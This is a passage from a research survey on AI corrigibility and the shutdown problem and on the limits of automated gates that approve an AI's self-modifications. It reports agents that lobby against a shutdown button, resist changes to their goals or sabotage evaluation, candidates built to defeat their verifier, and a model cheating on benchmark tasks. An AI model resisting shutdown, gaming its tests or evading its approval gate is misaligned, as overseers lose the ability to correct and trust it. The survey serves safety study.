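Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical events might fix this problem. They were less hopeful about fixing the problem with successors, because the compensation that causes it is central to the technique. They also pointed out that U_S is hard to write. An agent halfway through constructing a building could endanger people by stopping its machines at once, and dismantling everything safely could take days.

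### Holtman's car factory

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), Holtman claimed to meet all five requirements. His example is an agent that runs a car factory. Until people press a button to stop petrol-car production, each petrol car earns the agent 2 points and each electric car earns it 1. After the press, each petrol car loses the agent 2 points. The agent can build ten cars per time step, or build nine and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. With these rewards, it lobbies for a later press. In Holtman's simulations, the lobbying stopped when he compensated the agent by raising the reward for electric cars after the press to exactly 2 points. At 2.5 points, the agent lobbied for an earlier press.

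Holtman's agent calculates its compensation from the state of the world at the moment of the press. It receives what it could still have earned from that state by normal work, minus what it can earn after the press. This removes the incentive in the coin example. After tails, normal work is worth nothing, so a press is worth nothing too. Building the arm therefore has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 points, the same as watching.

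He also stores the reward function inside the simulated world, where the agent or other processes can change it. He thinks the 2015 result on successors arose partly because nothing in its model could change the utility function. His agent judges the future by its present reward function, like the realistic agent of Everitt and colleagues. He proves that, if the button could be pressed, the agent will protect the part of the function that governs its behaviour after the button is pressed.

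This covers later versions of the agent, but not separate machines that it builds. When the simulated agent could add a second assembly line, and a line that obeyed stop signals cost the same as one that did not, it was indifferent between them. Holtman therefore added a penalty of 10,000 points for any state in which an agent with the post-press goals could not earn at least 5 points. The agent then chose the line that it could stop. It still had no reason to prefer a stoppable line if the line built only petrol engines, because the reward function counts finished cars. Holtman expects advanced agents to keep control of their sub-agents anyway, since they may want to give them new tasks. But being able to stop the engine line does not give an agent a reason to stop it when people press the button.

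Meeting the requirements about the button itself depends on engineering. The agent leaves the button alone if disabling it reduces production by 1% during one time step, but may disable it if doing so increases production by 1%. Such a gain is plausible. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) gives the example of an AI that finds a slightly better use for the button's parts. Holtman's answer is to make interference take more resources. For example, the agent could treat the button as pressed if regular signed messages from a remote centre stop arriving, so that it would have to steal the centre's key to disable the button.

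His proof also assumes that the agent can always preserve its reward function. An offer of six extra petrol cars was enough to make the simulated agent delete its compensating term and then begin to lobby. With a penalty of 10,000 points for changing the function, the offer had to be about 5,000 cars. But if the penalty is too high, the agent will devote a lot of resources to protection against giant meteorites, and anyone who threatens to alter its reward function can extort cars from it.

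Another assumption is that the rest of the world reacts in the same way whichever reward function the agent contains. Holtman found that without this assumption, the agent has an incentive to build a device that detects the post-press reward function and sabotages any agent that has it. The real agent never contains that function on its own, so the sabotage happens only in the calculation of the compensation, where it lowers the amount subtracted. This incentive is another consequence of the negative sign, and Holtman gives a more complex formula that avoids it.

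His agent still plans as though nobody will press the button. In one simulation, it interrupted production to improve the petrol line just before the button was pressed, and never used the improvement. He reports later finding that an agent can provably satisfy all the requirements and still do some "lobbying for other reasons". Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, classify his later work as utility indifference and conclude that no existing algorithm met all the requirements. They describe a variant, causal indifference, that gives the agent an incentive to stay prepared for shutdown and to avoid building sub-agents that resist it.

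### Thornley's theorems and incomplete preferences

The 2015 failures concern particular formulas, so a better formula might avoid them. In 2024, Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, asked which kinds of preference cause the trouble, whatever the formula. He considers an agent that can prevent a button from being pressed, cause it to be pressed, or leave it alone. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out his assumptions, including that the agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available, that its preferences are transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C), and that it plans by working backwards from its last decision.

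Under these conditions, the agent chooses the action whose overall prospect it prefers. It prevents the button from being pressed if it expects to achieve more by continuing to run, and causes it to be pressed if it expects to do better switched off. Most agents with work to do are likely to expect more from continuing. Decision theorists often treat these assumptions as part of rationality, so a designer cannot easily dismiss them as defects of one model.

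Thornley gives up *completeness*, the usual assumption that an agent ranks any two outcomes or is indifferent between them. He proposes to train agents that have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. The plant's agent would prefer 9 points to 8 points, both in ten-hour runs, but would have no preference between either of these and 15 points in a twenty-hour run. This lack of preference differs from indifference, because an agent that was indifferent between the 8 points and the 15 would have to prefer the 9 points to the 15.

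Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each running time is. Suppose it expects 5 points from a short run and 10 from a long one. Hiding the readings makes a long run more likely but lowers the score by one point in either case, to 4 and 9, so the agent does not hide them. It needs no compensating term, and it does not have to plan as though nobody will press the button, because it also counts what happens in short runs.

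A standard objection is that an agent with gaps in its ranking can lose through a series of trades. It could exchange 9 points in a short run for 15 points in a long one, then exchange those for 8 points in a short run, without acting against a preference. It can avoid the loss by refusing any option worse than one it gave up earlier. A harder problem is training an agent to have these preferences, which the theorem assumes it already has. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) imposes a related condition, that the agent's preferences among tasks and its preferences about shutdown must not depend on each other.

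Thornley states the problem as designing an agent that shuts down when its shutdown button is pressed, does not try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He leaves out the successor requirement, so an agent that meets all three conditions could still build a machine that ignores the button.

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) drop the requirement that an AI not provoke its own shutdown. They propose AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down. Such an AI would have less reason to seek lasting power, but it might manipulate or threaten people to make them press the button. Soares and colleagues had raised this objection, and Goldstein and Robinson argue that designers can overcome it.

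### Nayebi's agent that asks permission

Another approach relies on uncertainty. According to *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed in 2017 that an AI will accept shutdown if it optimises a person's utility but is unsure what that utility is. The result requires an agent that already tries to serve the person, which nobody knows how to ensure. Soares and colleagues had already objected that uncertainty does not help if the programmers describe the target wrongly. An agent told to maximise people's inner satisfaction might study which drugs best produce it, and resist anyone who tried to stop it.

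Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, keeps the game from the 2017 work but rewards deference directly. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a person to approve it or shut the agent down. It maximises a weighted sum of five utilities, listed here from the largest weight to the smallest:

- waiting for approval, worth +1, against −1 for acting at once or switching itself off
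- keeping the off switch usable
- making only true statements, worth +1, against −1 for any lie
- avoiding side effects that close off future options
- doing the task

If task results range from −1 to 1, weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 satisfy Nayebi's conditions. If the agent waits but lies, causes the greatest possible side effects and gets the worst task result, its total is 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1. If it acts without permission and everything else goes perfectly, its total is at most −7 + 4 + 1 = −2. Waiting always scores higher, so the agent always waits. Similar comparisons show that it never lies and keeps its side effects to a minimum. Nayebi calls the published version the "first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game".

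The agent meets the requirements on obedience, prevention and provocation by doing only what a person approves, which limits its normal work and requires people to judge every proposal. Nayebi gives an example in which a perfectly corrigible agent does harm because the person approves everything. He therefore also has to assume that people shut the agent down whenever they expect its action to do worse than shutdown.

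Soares and colleagues had argued against adding penalties for deception to an agent that still gains from deceiving, because it would look for ways to influence people that the definition of deception does not cover. Nayebi's definition of a lie covers only false statements, and he acknowledges that true statements can leave out crucial facts. He relies on the penalty for side effects to close this gap, so the protection depends on how good the designer's list of side effects is.

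The guarantees become much weaker when the game lasts for many steps. Future rewards could outweigh the penalty for acting now, so the theorem needs an agent that cares little about the future. Nayebi puts the limit on the discount factor at one third when the guarantee relies on the weights alone. His conditions actually require less than one ninth, which means a point at the next step must be worth less than a ninth of a point now. This is because the smallest safety margin is at most the weight on side effects, while the four safety weights are each at least as large as that weight and add up to more than four times as much. For more patient agents, he suggests capping the rewards.

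The bound on gradual loss of control is also weak. Loss of control is measured from 0 (full human control) to 1 (none), and the bound allows up to a 99.6% chance that it rises above 0.9 over 100 steps. The guarantee that people benefit overall holds only if every approved step is expected to earn the highest possible task score and the agent has learned its utilities without error.

Nayebi's model meets the successor requirement by definition, because any agent that the first one creates inherits the same five utilities. The theorem therefore does not show that the first agent would choose to pass them on, which is where the 2015 design failed. Nayebi also accepts that an attacker could overwrite a descendant's utilities, and proves that no algorithm can determine, for every altered agent, whether it will ever violate the requirements. He instead recommends repeated checks that each cover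 a limited number of steps.

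## Automatic approval of upgrades

Nayebi's agent waits for a person to approve each proposal. If an AI proposed thousands of changes to its own code, people would have to review every one, so its developers have a reason to automate approval. In an automated design, the AI proposes a change to itself, a gate accepts or rejects it, and whichever version is in place afterwards proposes the next change. The gate might be a set of tests, a reward model (a model trained to score outputs) or a second AI that reviews code. Moser and colleagues asked what such a gate can guarantee if there are no restrictions on the programs it checks.

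### Programs, scores and gates

Moser and colleagues treat an agent as a program. A trained model and the code that runs it together form a string of bits, and every such string corresponds to a whole number. A gate is a program that takes two of these numbers, *p* for the current agent and *q* for the candidate, and outputs "accept" or "reject". It must always halt with one of these outputs, because the loop would stall if the gate ran forever.

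The *true score* J(p) measures how good an agent p really is. It need not be computable, because it may depend on how the agent behaves in situations that nobody will ever test. The candidate q is an improvement if J(q) > J(p). A gate is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts all of them. Either property alone is easy to get, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

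The first theorem uses a simple true score. A program scores 1 if it outputs 1 when it receives the input 0. It scores 0 if it outputs anything else or never halts. In the water plant, the input 0 could be the stop signal and the output 1 the command that stops the pump. Even for this score, no gate is both sound and complete.

### A candidate that consults the gate

For any gate, the proof constructs a candidate that the gate judges wrongly. The candidate runs the gate on its own text, so it needs access to that text. It cannot contain a full copy of itself, because that copy would have to contain another copy, and so on.

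The following English instruction avoids this problem: Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:". Anyone who carries it out writes down the whole instruction. It works because the same words appear once as a command and once as the text that the command copies. A program can reproduce its own text in the same way and then pass it to another routine instead of printing it.

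The general result is Kleene's recursion theorem. The logician Stephen Kleene stated and proved it in 1938 with little explanation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Recursive Functions*. Let *f* be any computable procedure that turns every program into some program. The theorem states that there is a program *e* that behaves exactly like f(e). The proof takes four steps:

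1. For any program *x*, let d(x) be the program that runs *x* on the text of *x*, treats the result as a program, and runs that program on its own input. A computer can always write d(x), because it only has to insert the text of *x* into a template.
2. Let *v* be a program that turns any *x* into f(d(x)).
3. Let *e* be d(v). By step 1, *e* runs *v* on the text of *v*, which produces f(d(v)), and then runs f(d(v)).
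4. Since d(v) is *e*, the program *e* behaves like f(e).

Now suppose that the plant's current program *p* ignores the stop signal, so J(p) = 0. Let *f* turn any program *e* into one that responds to the stop signal by running the gate on *p* and *e*. If the gate accepts *e*, the new program ignores the signal, and if the gate rejects *e*, it obeys. By Kleene's theorem, some program *q* behaves exactly like f(q). When the stop signal arrives, *q* runs the gate on *p* and *q* and does the opposite of what the result implies.

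| Gate's verdict on *q* | What *q* does at the stop signal | J(q) | Gate's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Ignores it | 0 | It accepted a program that is no better than *p*, so it is not sound |
| Reject | Obeys it | 1 | It rejected an improvement, so it is not complete |

The gate cannot avoid the mistake by running *q*, because *q* would run the gate, which would run *q* again, without end. Since the gate has to halt, it must decide without running *q* to completion. It could instead detect the copy of itself in the text of *q* and reject every program of this kind. But then *q* obeys the stop signal, so the gate has rejected a good program. A cautious designer may accept this, since the theorem allows a gate that is sound but not complete.

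The argument covers many other scores, such as the success rate on a benchmark or the expected reward in a changing environment. Moser and colleagues require only that the score depend on what a program does, not how it is written, and that one possible behaviour score higher than another. The candidate then imitates the worse behaviour if the gate accepts it and the better one if the gate rejects it.

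### What this adds to Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that any property of what programs compute is undecidable if some programs have it and others don't. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, contrasts such properties with structural ones. For example, a gate can check whether a program's description has at most 100 states by counting them. But safety concerns what a system does, so Rice's theorem applies.

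Once the current program *p* is fixed, whether a candidate improves on *p* depends only on what the candidate computes. Some programs improve on *p* and others do not, so by Rice's theorem no gate can decide correctly in every case. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) derives the impossibility this way, without constructing a candidate.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their first theorem nearly restates Rice's and that their proof techniques are classical. They claim three additions. First, their proof constructs the candidate that defeats the gate, and this candidate uses the gate's verdict, much as a system might learn to exploit its evaluator. Second, they extend the argument to a task that looks easier than judging every candidate. Third, they identify conditions under which the guarantees hold again. The first addition is the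 weakest, since textbooks also use Kleene's theorem to prove Rice's, with much the same construction. The work is valuable mainly because it states the problem of the gate exactly.

They also formalised their three numbered theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They did not formalise their results on random gates and on repeated updates. A computer also cannot check whether the definitions describe a real approval process.

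### Search, chance and secrecy

A developer may only need to find one improvement whenever the AI has proposed at least one, rather than get a verdict on every candidate. Moser and colleagues consider a searcher that receives the current program and the full code of the proposer, which may generate an endless list of candidates. The searcher must always halt, and it either picks a candidate from the list or reports that it found none. It is sound if every candidate it picks is an improvement. It is *weakly complete* if it always picks something when the list contains an improvement.

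This task is also impossible, because the same construction works for the proposer. Suppose the first item on its list is a program *q* and every later item is the current program *p*, which ignores the stop signal. When *q* receives the signal, it runs the searcher on *p* and the proposer's code. If the searcher picks *q*, then *q* ignores the signal; otherwise it obeys. By Kleene's theorem, a proposer can contain a program that refers to the proposer's own code in this way.

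If the searcher picks *q*, then *q* is no better than *p*. If it does not pick *q*, then *q* is the only improvement on the list, and the searcher must either wrongly report that it found nothing or pick *p*, which is no improvement on itself. Reading the proposer's code does not help the searcher, because that code makes *q* an improvement only if the searcher does not pick it.

Randomness doesn't help either. Suppose a gate tosses coins and must have at least a two-thirds chance of being right on every candidate. If it tosses three coins, there are eight sequences of results. An ordinary program can run the gate once for each sequence and accept the candidate if the gate accepts it at least four times. The gate accepts any improvement in at least six of the eight runs and anything else in at most two, so the ordinary program is always right. But the first theorem rules out such a program,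 so the random gate cannot exist. This works for any number of tosses, provided the gate always halts. The argument covers only gates that limit their chance of error on every candidate, while *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) studies gates that limit their average error over many proposals.

A developer could also keep the gate's code secret. A proposer that knows nothing about the gate cannot write the candidate that defeats it. That candidate still exists, so the gate is not right about every program, but a developer may only need it to be right about the programs that this particular proposer will write. Secrecy can help with that, as hiding the detector's code did in the Darwin Gödel Machine. But the protection weakens as the loop repeats, because the proposer learns something about the gate from every verdict and from any comments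 that a reviewer returns with a rejection. Moser and colleagues note that a proposer cut off from all feedback could not write the defeating candidate, and that this is a severe restriction.

A gate that changes with experience has the same problem. In each state it can reach, it acts like a fixed gate, so some candidate defeats it there. Dividing the work among several AIs makes no difference either, because a single program can simulate the whole group. The theorem then applies to a proposer and a reviewer that exchange messages, as long as replacing the proposer alone can change the outcome from bad to good.

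The theorem covers only procedures that a computer can carry out from start to finish, so it does not apply to a gate that consults a person. Moser and colleagues see this as a reason to base some decisions on judgments from outside the loop. But the theorem does not imply that a person would judge correctly. People can approve harmful changes, and a proposer that receives their verdicts can learn to predict those verdicts, just as it can learn to predict a program's.

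### Time limits restore a weaker guarantee

The impossibility result depends on letting programs run for any length of time. Developers usually set time limits and test a limited number of candidates. Moser and colleagues therefore define a *bounded score*, which is 1 if a program outputs 1 on input 0 within T steps, and 0 otherwise. They also limit the number of proposals to B and the time for generating each one to T_E steps.

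The searcher can now try everything:

1. It runs the current program for at most T steps and records its bounded score.
2. It gives the proposer at most T_E steps to produce the next candidate, and skips the candidate if the proposer takes longer.
3. It runs the candidate for at most T steps and picks it if its bounded score is higher than that of the current program.
4. It stops after B proposals and reports that it found nothing.

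This procedure always halts. If each run and each proposal is limited to one million steps, and there are 100 proposals, it simulates at most 201 million steps. Every candidate it picks has a higher bounded score than the current program. If the proposer meets its time limit and at least one of the B candidates has a higher bounded score than the current program, the searcher finds one.

The trap no longer works, because a candidate that runs the searcher inside itself needs more than T steps. It misses the deadline and scores 0, so the searcher is right not to pick it. The searcher may also calculate the limits separately for each program instead of using limits fixed in advance, as long as the calculation always halts.

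The guarantee also covers agents that interact with an environment for a fixed number of steps, if there are finitely many actions and observations, the probabilities and rewards are fractions that a computer can calculate, and the agent has a time limit for each action. The expected reward is then a finite sum, but it may still take too long to compute. If the water plant has ten possible sensor readings and the test lasts 30 steps, there can be 10³⁰ sequences of readings. A computer that evaluated a billion billion sequences per second would need more than 30,000 years.

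Researchers disagree about how much finite limits achieve. Gumbau Mezquita reports that Melo and colleagues argued in 2025 for restricting advanced AI to finite designs that always halt, because these can in principle be checked exhaustively. He objects that such a check covers only one configuration, and a system that modifies itself will move on to another. A gate can address this objection by checking each new configuration before it takes over. The time the checks require is a harder problem, because even a finite check can take far too long in the worst case.

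### Four tasks and a falling true score

Repeated updates can make the agent worse even when the gate makes no mistake about the bounded score. Moser and colleagues prove this with a series of simple programs. Suppose there are four tasks, and the test counts only correct answers given within the time limit. The true score counts every correct answer, however late. In the table, "fast" means correct within the limit and "slow" means correct but too late for the test.

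| Version | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Slow | Slow | Slow | Slow | 0 | 4 |
| Second | Fast | Slow | Slow | Wrong | 1 | 3 |
| Third | Fast | Fast | Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 2 |

The gate accepts both updates because the measured score rises each time. Each update turns one slow answer into a fast one and another slow answer into a wrong one, but the gate scores both slow and wrong answers as zero. With 2k tasks, the series has k updates, the measured score rises from 0 to k, and the true score falls from 2k to k. A single update could lower the true score further. Switching to a program that gives one fast answer and three wrong ones would raise the measured score from 0 to 1 and lower the true score from 4 to 1.

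None of these programs refers to itself or to the gate, and the problem does not require anyone to intend deception. Time limits block the self-referential candidate but cause this second problem by hiding the late answers.

The developer can detect the loss by sometimes repeating the test with a longer time limit. Once the limit is long enough for the slow answers, the three versions score 4, 3 and 2. Moser and colleagues recommend such checks, but they do not establish how fast the true score could fall if the proposer adapts to the schedule of checks, for instance by delaying its answers beyond the longer limit as well.

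Whether the drift matters depends on the requirement. If the operators need the pump to stop within one second, a late stop is worthless, and a test with a one-second limit measures what they care about. The true score can fall unnoticed only if it includes something that the test leaves out. For a broad aim such as "be a better research assistant", every practical test leaves out a lot.

### Why gates that demand proofs miss improvements

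A designer who does not want to rely on a limited test can require proof-carrying updates, as in the Gödel machine. The gate then accepts a candidate q only if it comes with a proof, in a fixed, sound formal system, that J(q) > J(p).

Such a gate is sound but incomplete, and Moser and colleagues show that it misses infinitely many improvements. A computer can list every update that has a proof by going through all possible proofs, but no computer can list every true improvement. A program that certainly obeys the stop signal is an improvement on *p* exactly when *p* fails to obey, so if a computer could list all true improvements, anyone could find out whether *p* obeys by running *p* while reading the list. Either *p* would eventually stop the pump, or the obedient program would eventually appear on the list. This method would work for every *p*, which contradicts Rice's theorem.

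So some true improvements have no proof. There must be infinitely many of them, because if there were finitely many, a programmer could add them by hand to the list of provable ones and get a complete list, which is impossible.

In this example, the difficulty comes from the old program. Suppose *p* never answers the stop signal because it is stuck in an endless calculation. A replacement that stops the pump at once is better, but the gate approves it only with a proof that *p* will never answer, and for some programs no such proof exists. The designer could drop the comparison and require only that the new program obeys this one signal. A record of the new program's run would then be sufficient proof, and every good candidate would have one. This solution fails for requirements that cover infinitely many situations, such as obeying every stop signal after any history of readings, because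 no finite record of runs covers them all. Some programs meet such a requirement even though there is no proof that they do.

### Worst cases and working systems

The candidate that defeats a gate is a counterexample, so it does not show how often the gate would fail in practice. Moser and colleagues state that their results do not rule out self-improvement or useful gates in restricted settings. They also note that automated research systems already run with time limits and finite numbers of candidates. For these systems, the more likely danger is that the test does not match the developer's aim.

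Gumbau Mezquita draws a stronger conclusion from the same mathematics and argues that a certificate of safety can last only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing. It does not follow that this is true of every individual system. Suppose the plant's programs may change how they set the pump's speed, but a fixed routine outside their control handles every stop signal first. The programs' behaviour can keep changing, and one proof about the fixed routine covers every version. Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but people can still prove things about programs designed to make such proofs possible. Gumbau Mezquita treats such restrictions as a loss of generality, so the disagreement is partly about what a general system must be free to change.

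He also argues that an AI supervisor would not help, because any supervisor able to audit a general AI would be a general AI too and would need its own supervisor. This problem is serious if the supervisor has to work out for itself whether a change is safe, but less so if the proposer must supply a proof, because a program that checks proofs can be much simpler than the system that finds them.

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) applies Rice's theorem to the property of being an artificial general intelligence. It concludes that no program can correctly recognise this property in every agent, and that plans for self-improvement are ill-posed if the AI has to certify its own generality. But the paper's agents must stay within a resource budget, while Rice's theorem concerns programs without such limits. A fixed budget can make a score computable, as the bounded searcher shows, so the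 paper's conclusion needs a further argument for cases in which the tasks are also finite.

A self-modifying system might also remove the gate. Zhang and colleagues prove that their self-modifying program can turn into any other program through a series of changes, including one without its original safety rules. They infer that only something outside the program's reach, such as separate hardware or an institution, can protect a rule unconditionally. Their proof uses an evaluator that permits every change, so it does not show that a strict gate would let the system remove the rules. It does show that a developer who stores the gate in code the AI may rewrite is relying on the gate to reject changes that would remove or weaken it.

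A test of a current model shows how much can depend on the scoring rule. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that it completes half the time. METR found more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same standard set-up. It defines cheating as raising the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task forbids. The estimate depended on how METR scored these attempts.

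| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of the test suite's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more.

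METR was evaluating a finished model, not running a gate, but a gate could face the same problem. A gate that accepted any successor with an estimated time horizon above 16 hours would reject this model under the first rule and accept it under the other two, although the model's behaviour was the same in all three cases. Kleene's theorem plays no part in this, since the tests were finite and the difficulty was deciding which successes should count.

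METR used evidence from outside the test to reach a conclusion. Other benchmark results supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had to approve the published account, though METR states that the review did not change its conclusions. METR also warns that a future model with less visible misconduct could be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid detection. Similarly, an automatic gate that rejects candidates whenever it detects cheating would still accept those whose cheating it cannot detect.

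## Errors that add up over many upgrades

No automatic gate can classify every program correctly, so a designer may tolerate occasional mistakes. Suppose the gate in the water plant has a 0.1% chance of accepting each harmful change the AI proposes, and its errors are independent. After 1,000 harmful proposals, the chance that it has accepted at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. After 5,000, it is over 99%. If one proposal in ten is harmful, the chance reaches 63% after about 10,000 proposals in total.

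### An agent that chooses its successors almost perfectly

An agent that picks its own successors can also get worse even if every gate works correctly. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) starts from the model of Everitt and colleagues, in which a perfect optimiser loses nothing by being able to change itself, provided it judges changes by its present goals. The paper then lets the agent optimise imperfectly, so its choices, including its choice of successor, may be worth up to ε less than the best ones.

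Suppose the plant's agent gets one point for every hour in which the tank is at least half full. Each hour's point counts 0.9 times as much as the previous hour's, so the highest possible total is 10. The agent's tolerance ε is 0.01, a thousandth of that total. A new version takes over every hour. The first 66 versions run the plant perfectly, and all later ones let the tank run dry. Discounted to the first hour, the lost points are worth 10 × 0.9⁶⁶ ≈ 0.00955, so this plan is within the tolerance. When hour 67 arrives, the loss is the full 10 points.

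In general, a loss of *d* at step *t* counts as a loss of γᵗ⁻¹*d* at the first step, where γ is the discount factor. If the first agent tolerates a loss of ε, *d* can be as large as ε/γᵗ⁻¹, up to the maximum of 1/(1 − γ). When γ is 0.9, the possible loss doubles about every seven hours. When γ is 0.99 and the relative tolerance is the same, the plant could run for about 690 hours before it failed.

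Errors from imperfect knowledge do not add up in this way. Suppose the agent optimises perfectly but misjudges the utility of each hour by up to 0.01 points. It may overrate a bad plan and underrate a good one, so it can lose up to 0.02 points per hour, or 0.2 points in total. This limit is the same in hour 1,000 as in hour 1, because the agent never installs a successor that would do worse by its own slightly wrong standard. If its predictions are instead wrong by up to one percentage point, the limit is much higher, at 1.65 points, but it doesn't grow either.

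These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every imperfect optimiser deteriorates like this. Their model also leaves out people who could correct the agent. If the designers cared only about the discounted total, they would lose just 0.01 points. The result matters if they added the discount to make the calculation easier but care about later hours as much as early ones. The more reassuring result about knowledge assumes that the agent's errors stay within the limit in every possible situation, including ones it has never met.

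The failure in the example comes from a single flaw with a delayed effect. An exact check of each new version against the same tolerance would reject the second version, whose loss is already 0.0106. But real checks are sometimes wrong, so the designer again has to limit how often they are.

### A fixed budget for mistakes

The designer can make the gate stricter over time. Suppose the chance of accepting the *k*th proposal, if it is harmful, is at most 0.05/(k(k + 1)). This limit is 2.5% for the first proposal, 0.83% for the second and 0.42% for the third. The limits never add up to more than 5%, however many proposals follow. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their probabilities, so the lifetime risk of accepting a harmful proposal is at most 5%.

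A gate this strict may also reject nearly all good changes. Arsenios Scrivens examines this problem in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, a preprint from March 2026. Let δₙ be the chance that the gate accepts the *n*th proposal if it is unsafe, and aₙ the chance if it is safe. Scrivens requires the sum of all δₙ to be finite, which keeps the total risk bounded, and the sum of all aₙ to be infinite, so that improvement never stops. Scrivens treats every safe change as an improvement.

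The main argument concerns a gate that sees only a summary *x* of each change, such as its test scores. Let P⁺(x) be the probability of *x* among safe changes and P⁻(x) its probability among unsafe ones. The ratio L(x) = P⁺(x)/P⁻(x) measures how strongly *x* indicates a safe change. If A is the set of summaries that the gate accepts, then

a = Σ P⁺(x) = Σ L(x)P⁻(x), with both sums over *x* in A.

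The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard limit on sums of products, gives

a ≤ √(Σ L(x)²P⁻(x)) × √(Σ P⁻(x)).

The second sum covers only A, so it equals δ. Extending the first sum to all possible summaries can only increase it, and the square root of the extended sum is a constant C that does not depend on the gate. Therefore a ≤ C√δ. A gate that makes few mistakes must reject most good changes, unless C is very large.

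Suppose the summary is a single number that follows a bell curve for both kinds of change, and the two averages are one standard deviation apart (a *separation* of 1). C is then about 1.65. If the gate allows a risk of 0.01/n³ on the *n*th proposal, the total risk is about 1.2%. The bound on aₙ then falls in proportion to 1/n^1.5, and the bounds for all proposals sum to 0.43, so even if every proposal were safe, the gate would accept fewer than one on average, however many it received.

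Scrivens uses a more general inequality, Hölder's, which replaces √δ with δ^β for an exponent β that can be closer to 1. This extends the result to every schedule in which the risk falls at least as fast as 1/nᵖ for some p above 1. In the preprint, Scrivens acknowledges that the single-step bound is standard and presents the combination of the two requirements as the contribution.

For a limited number of proposals and the same two bell curves, we can calculate the best gate exactly. It divides the risk budget equally among the proposals and accepts every change whose summary is above a threshold. With a million proposals and a budget of 1, the risk per proposal is one in a million, which puts the threshold 4.75 standard deviations above the average for unsafe changes. That is 3.75 standard deviations above the average for safe changes, so the gate accepts only about 87 in a million safe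 changes.

| Proposals | Risk allowed per proposal | Chance of accepting a safe change | Expected acceptances if all are safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 9.24% | 9.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.33% | 32.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.0087% | 87.2 |

The budget of 1 is lenient. If all million proposals were unsafe, the gate would have a 63% chance of accepting at least one, as in the opening example. The figure of 87 applies only if all the proposals are safe. If only half were, the gate would accept about 44 safe ones.

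### Where the limit does not apply

The bound depends on safe and unsafe changes producing overlapping summaries. The full programs do not overlap, since each one is either safe or unsafe. A gate that examines the whole program can therefore avoid the bound in principle, although it may not be able to determine whether the program is safe.

Scrivens contrasts gates that classify summaries with gates that verify safety by proof. Suppose the plant's designer has proved that the present program keeps the water at least 10 cm below the rim, and that changing its parameters by one unit moves the water level by at most 2 cm. Every program less than 5 units from the present one is then safe, so the gate only has to measure that distance. In the preprint, a verifier of this kind accepts about 500,000 of the million proposals with no risk.

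But the distance is also a single-number summary. The bound does not apply to the verifier because no unsafe program has a distance below 5, so safe and unsafe changes do not overlap there. Whether the bound applies therefore depends on what the gate measures, and it is not a general limit on gates that classify changes.

The comparison also assumes that a suitable proof exists. The figure of 500,000 means that about half of all proposals fall inside one region around the original program. Programs in that region are not guaranteed to be much better than the original, and the system needs a new proof to leave it. Scrivens tried the method on GPT-2, a small language model, counting a version as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice the starting value. All 50 versions tested inside the region were safe, but so were 92 of 100 outside it. The size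 of the region came from an estimate of how quickly perplexity changes, so the method did not prove that every version inside was safe. With calculated bounds instead of estimates, the region for an architecture the size of a seven-billion-parameter model had room for about two training steps.

The main theorem does not cover some schedules with a finite total risk. One example is a risk that falls like 1/(n(ln n)²), which is slower than any schedule the theorem covers. For the two bell curves, the best gate then meets both requirements, because its chance of accepting a safe change falls slowly enough for the sum to be infinite. The preprint concedes in its main text that the impossibility may not hold for such schedules, but a passage in its appendix claims it for every schedule with a finite sum. The limits in the table still hold, so improvement would continue but become very slow.

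### Testing until the evidence is strong enough

The figure of 87 also depends heavily on the separation. Scrivens cites measured separations between 0.059 and 0.091 in three physical systems, and at those separations the best gate would accept fewer than two safe changes in a million. With a separation of 5, it would accept about 597,000 out of a million, more than the verifier would. More testing can often increase the separation. If the summary is an average of independent test results, 25 times as many results make the separation five times as large.

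The gate that Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, propose can gather evidence in this way. It replaces the Gödel machine's proof with a statistical test of whether a candidate scores higher than the current version on a stated measure. The test works as follows:

1. The system selects a candidate, using any information it likes.
2. The gate freezes the candidate, the current version, the measure and the rules of the test.
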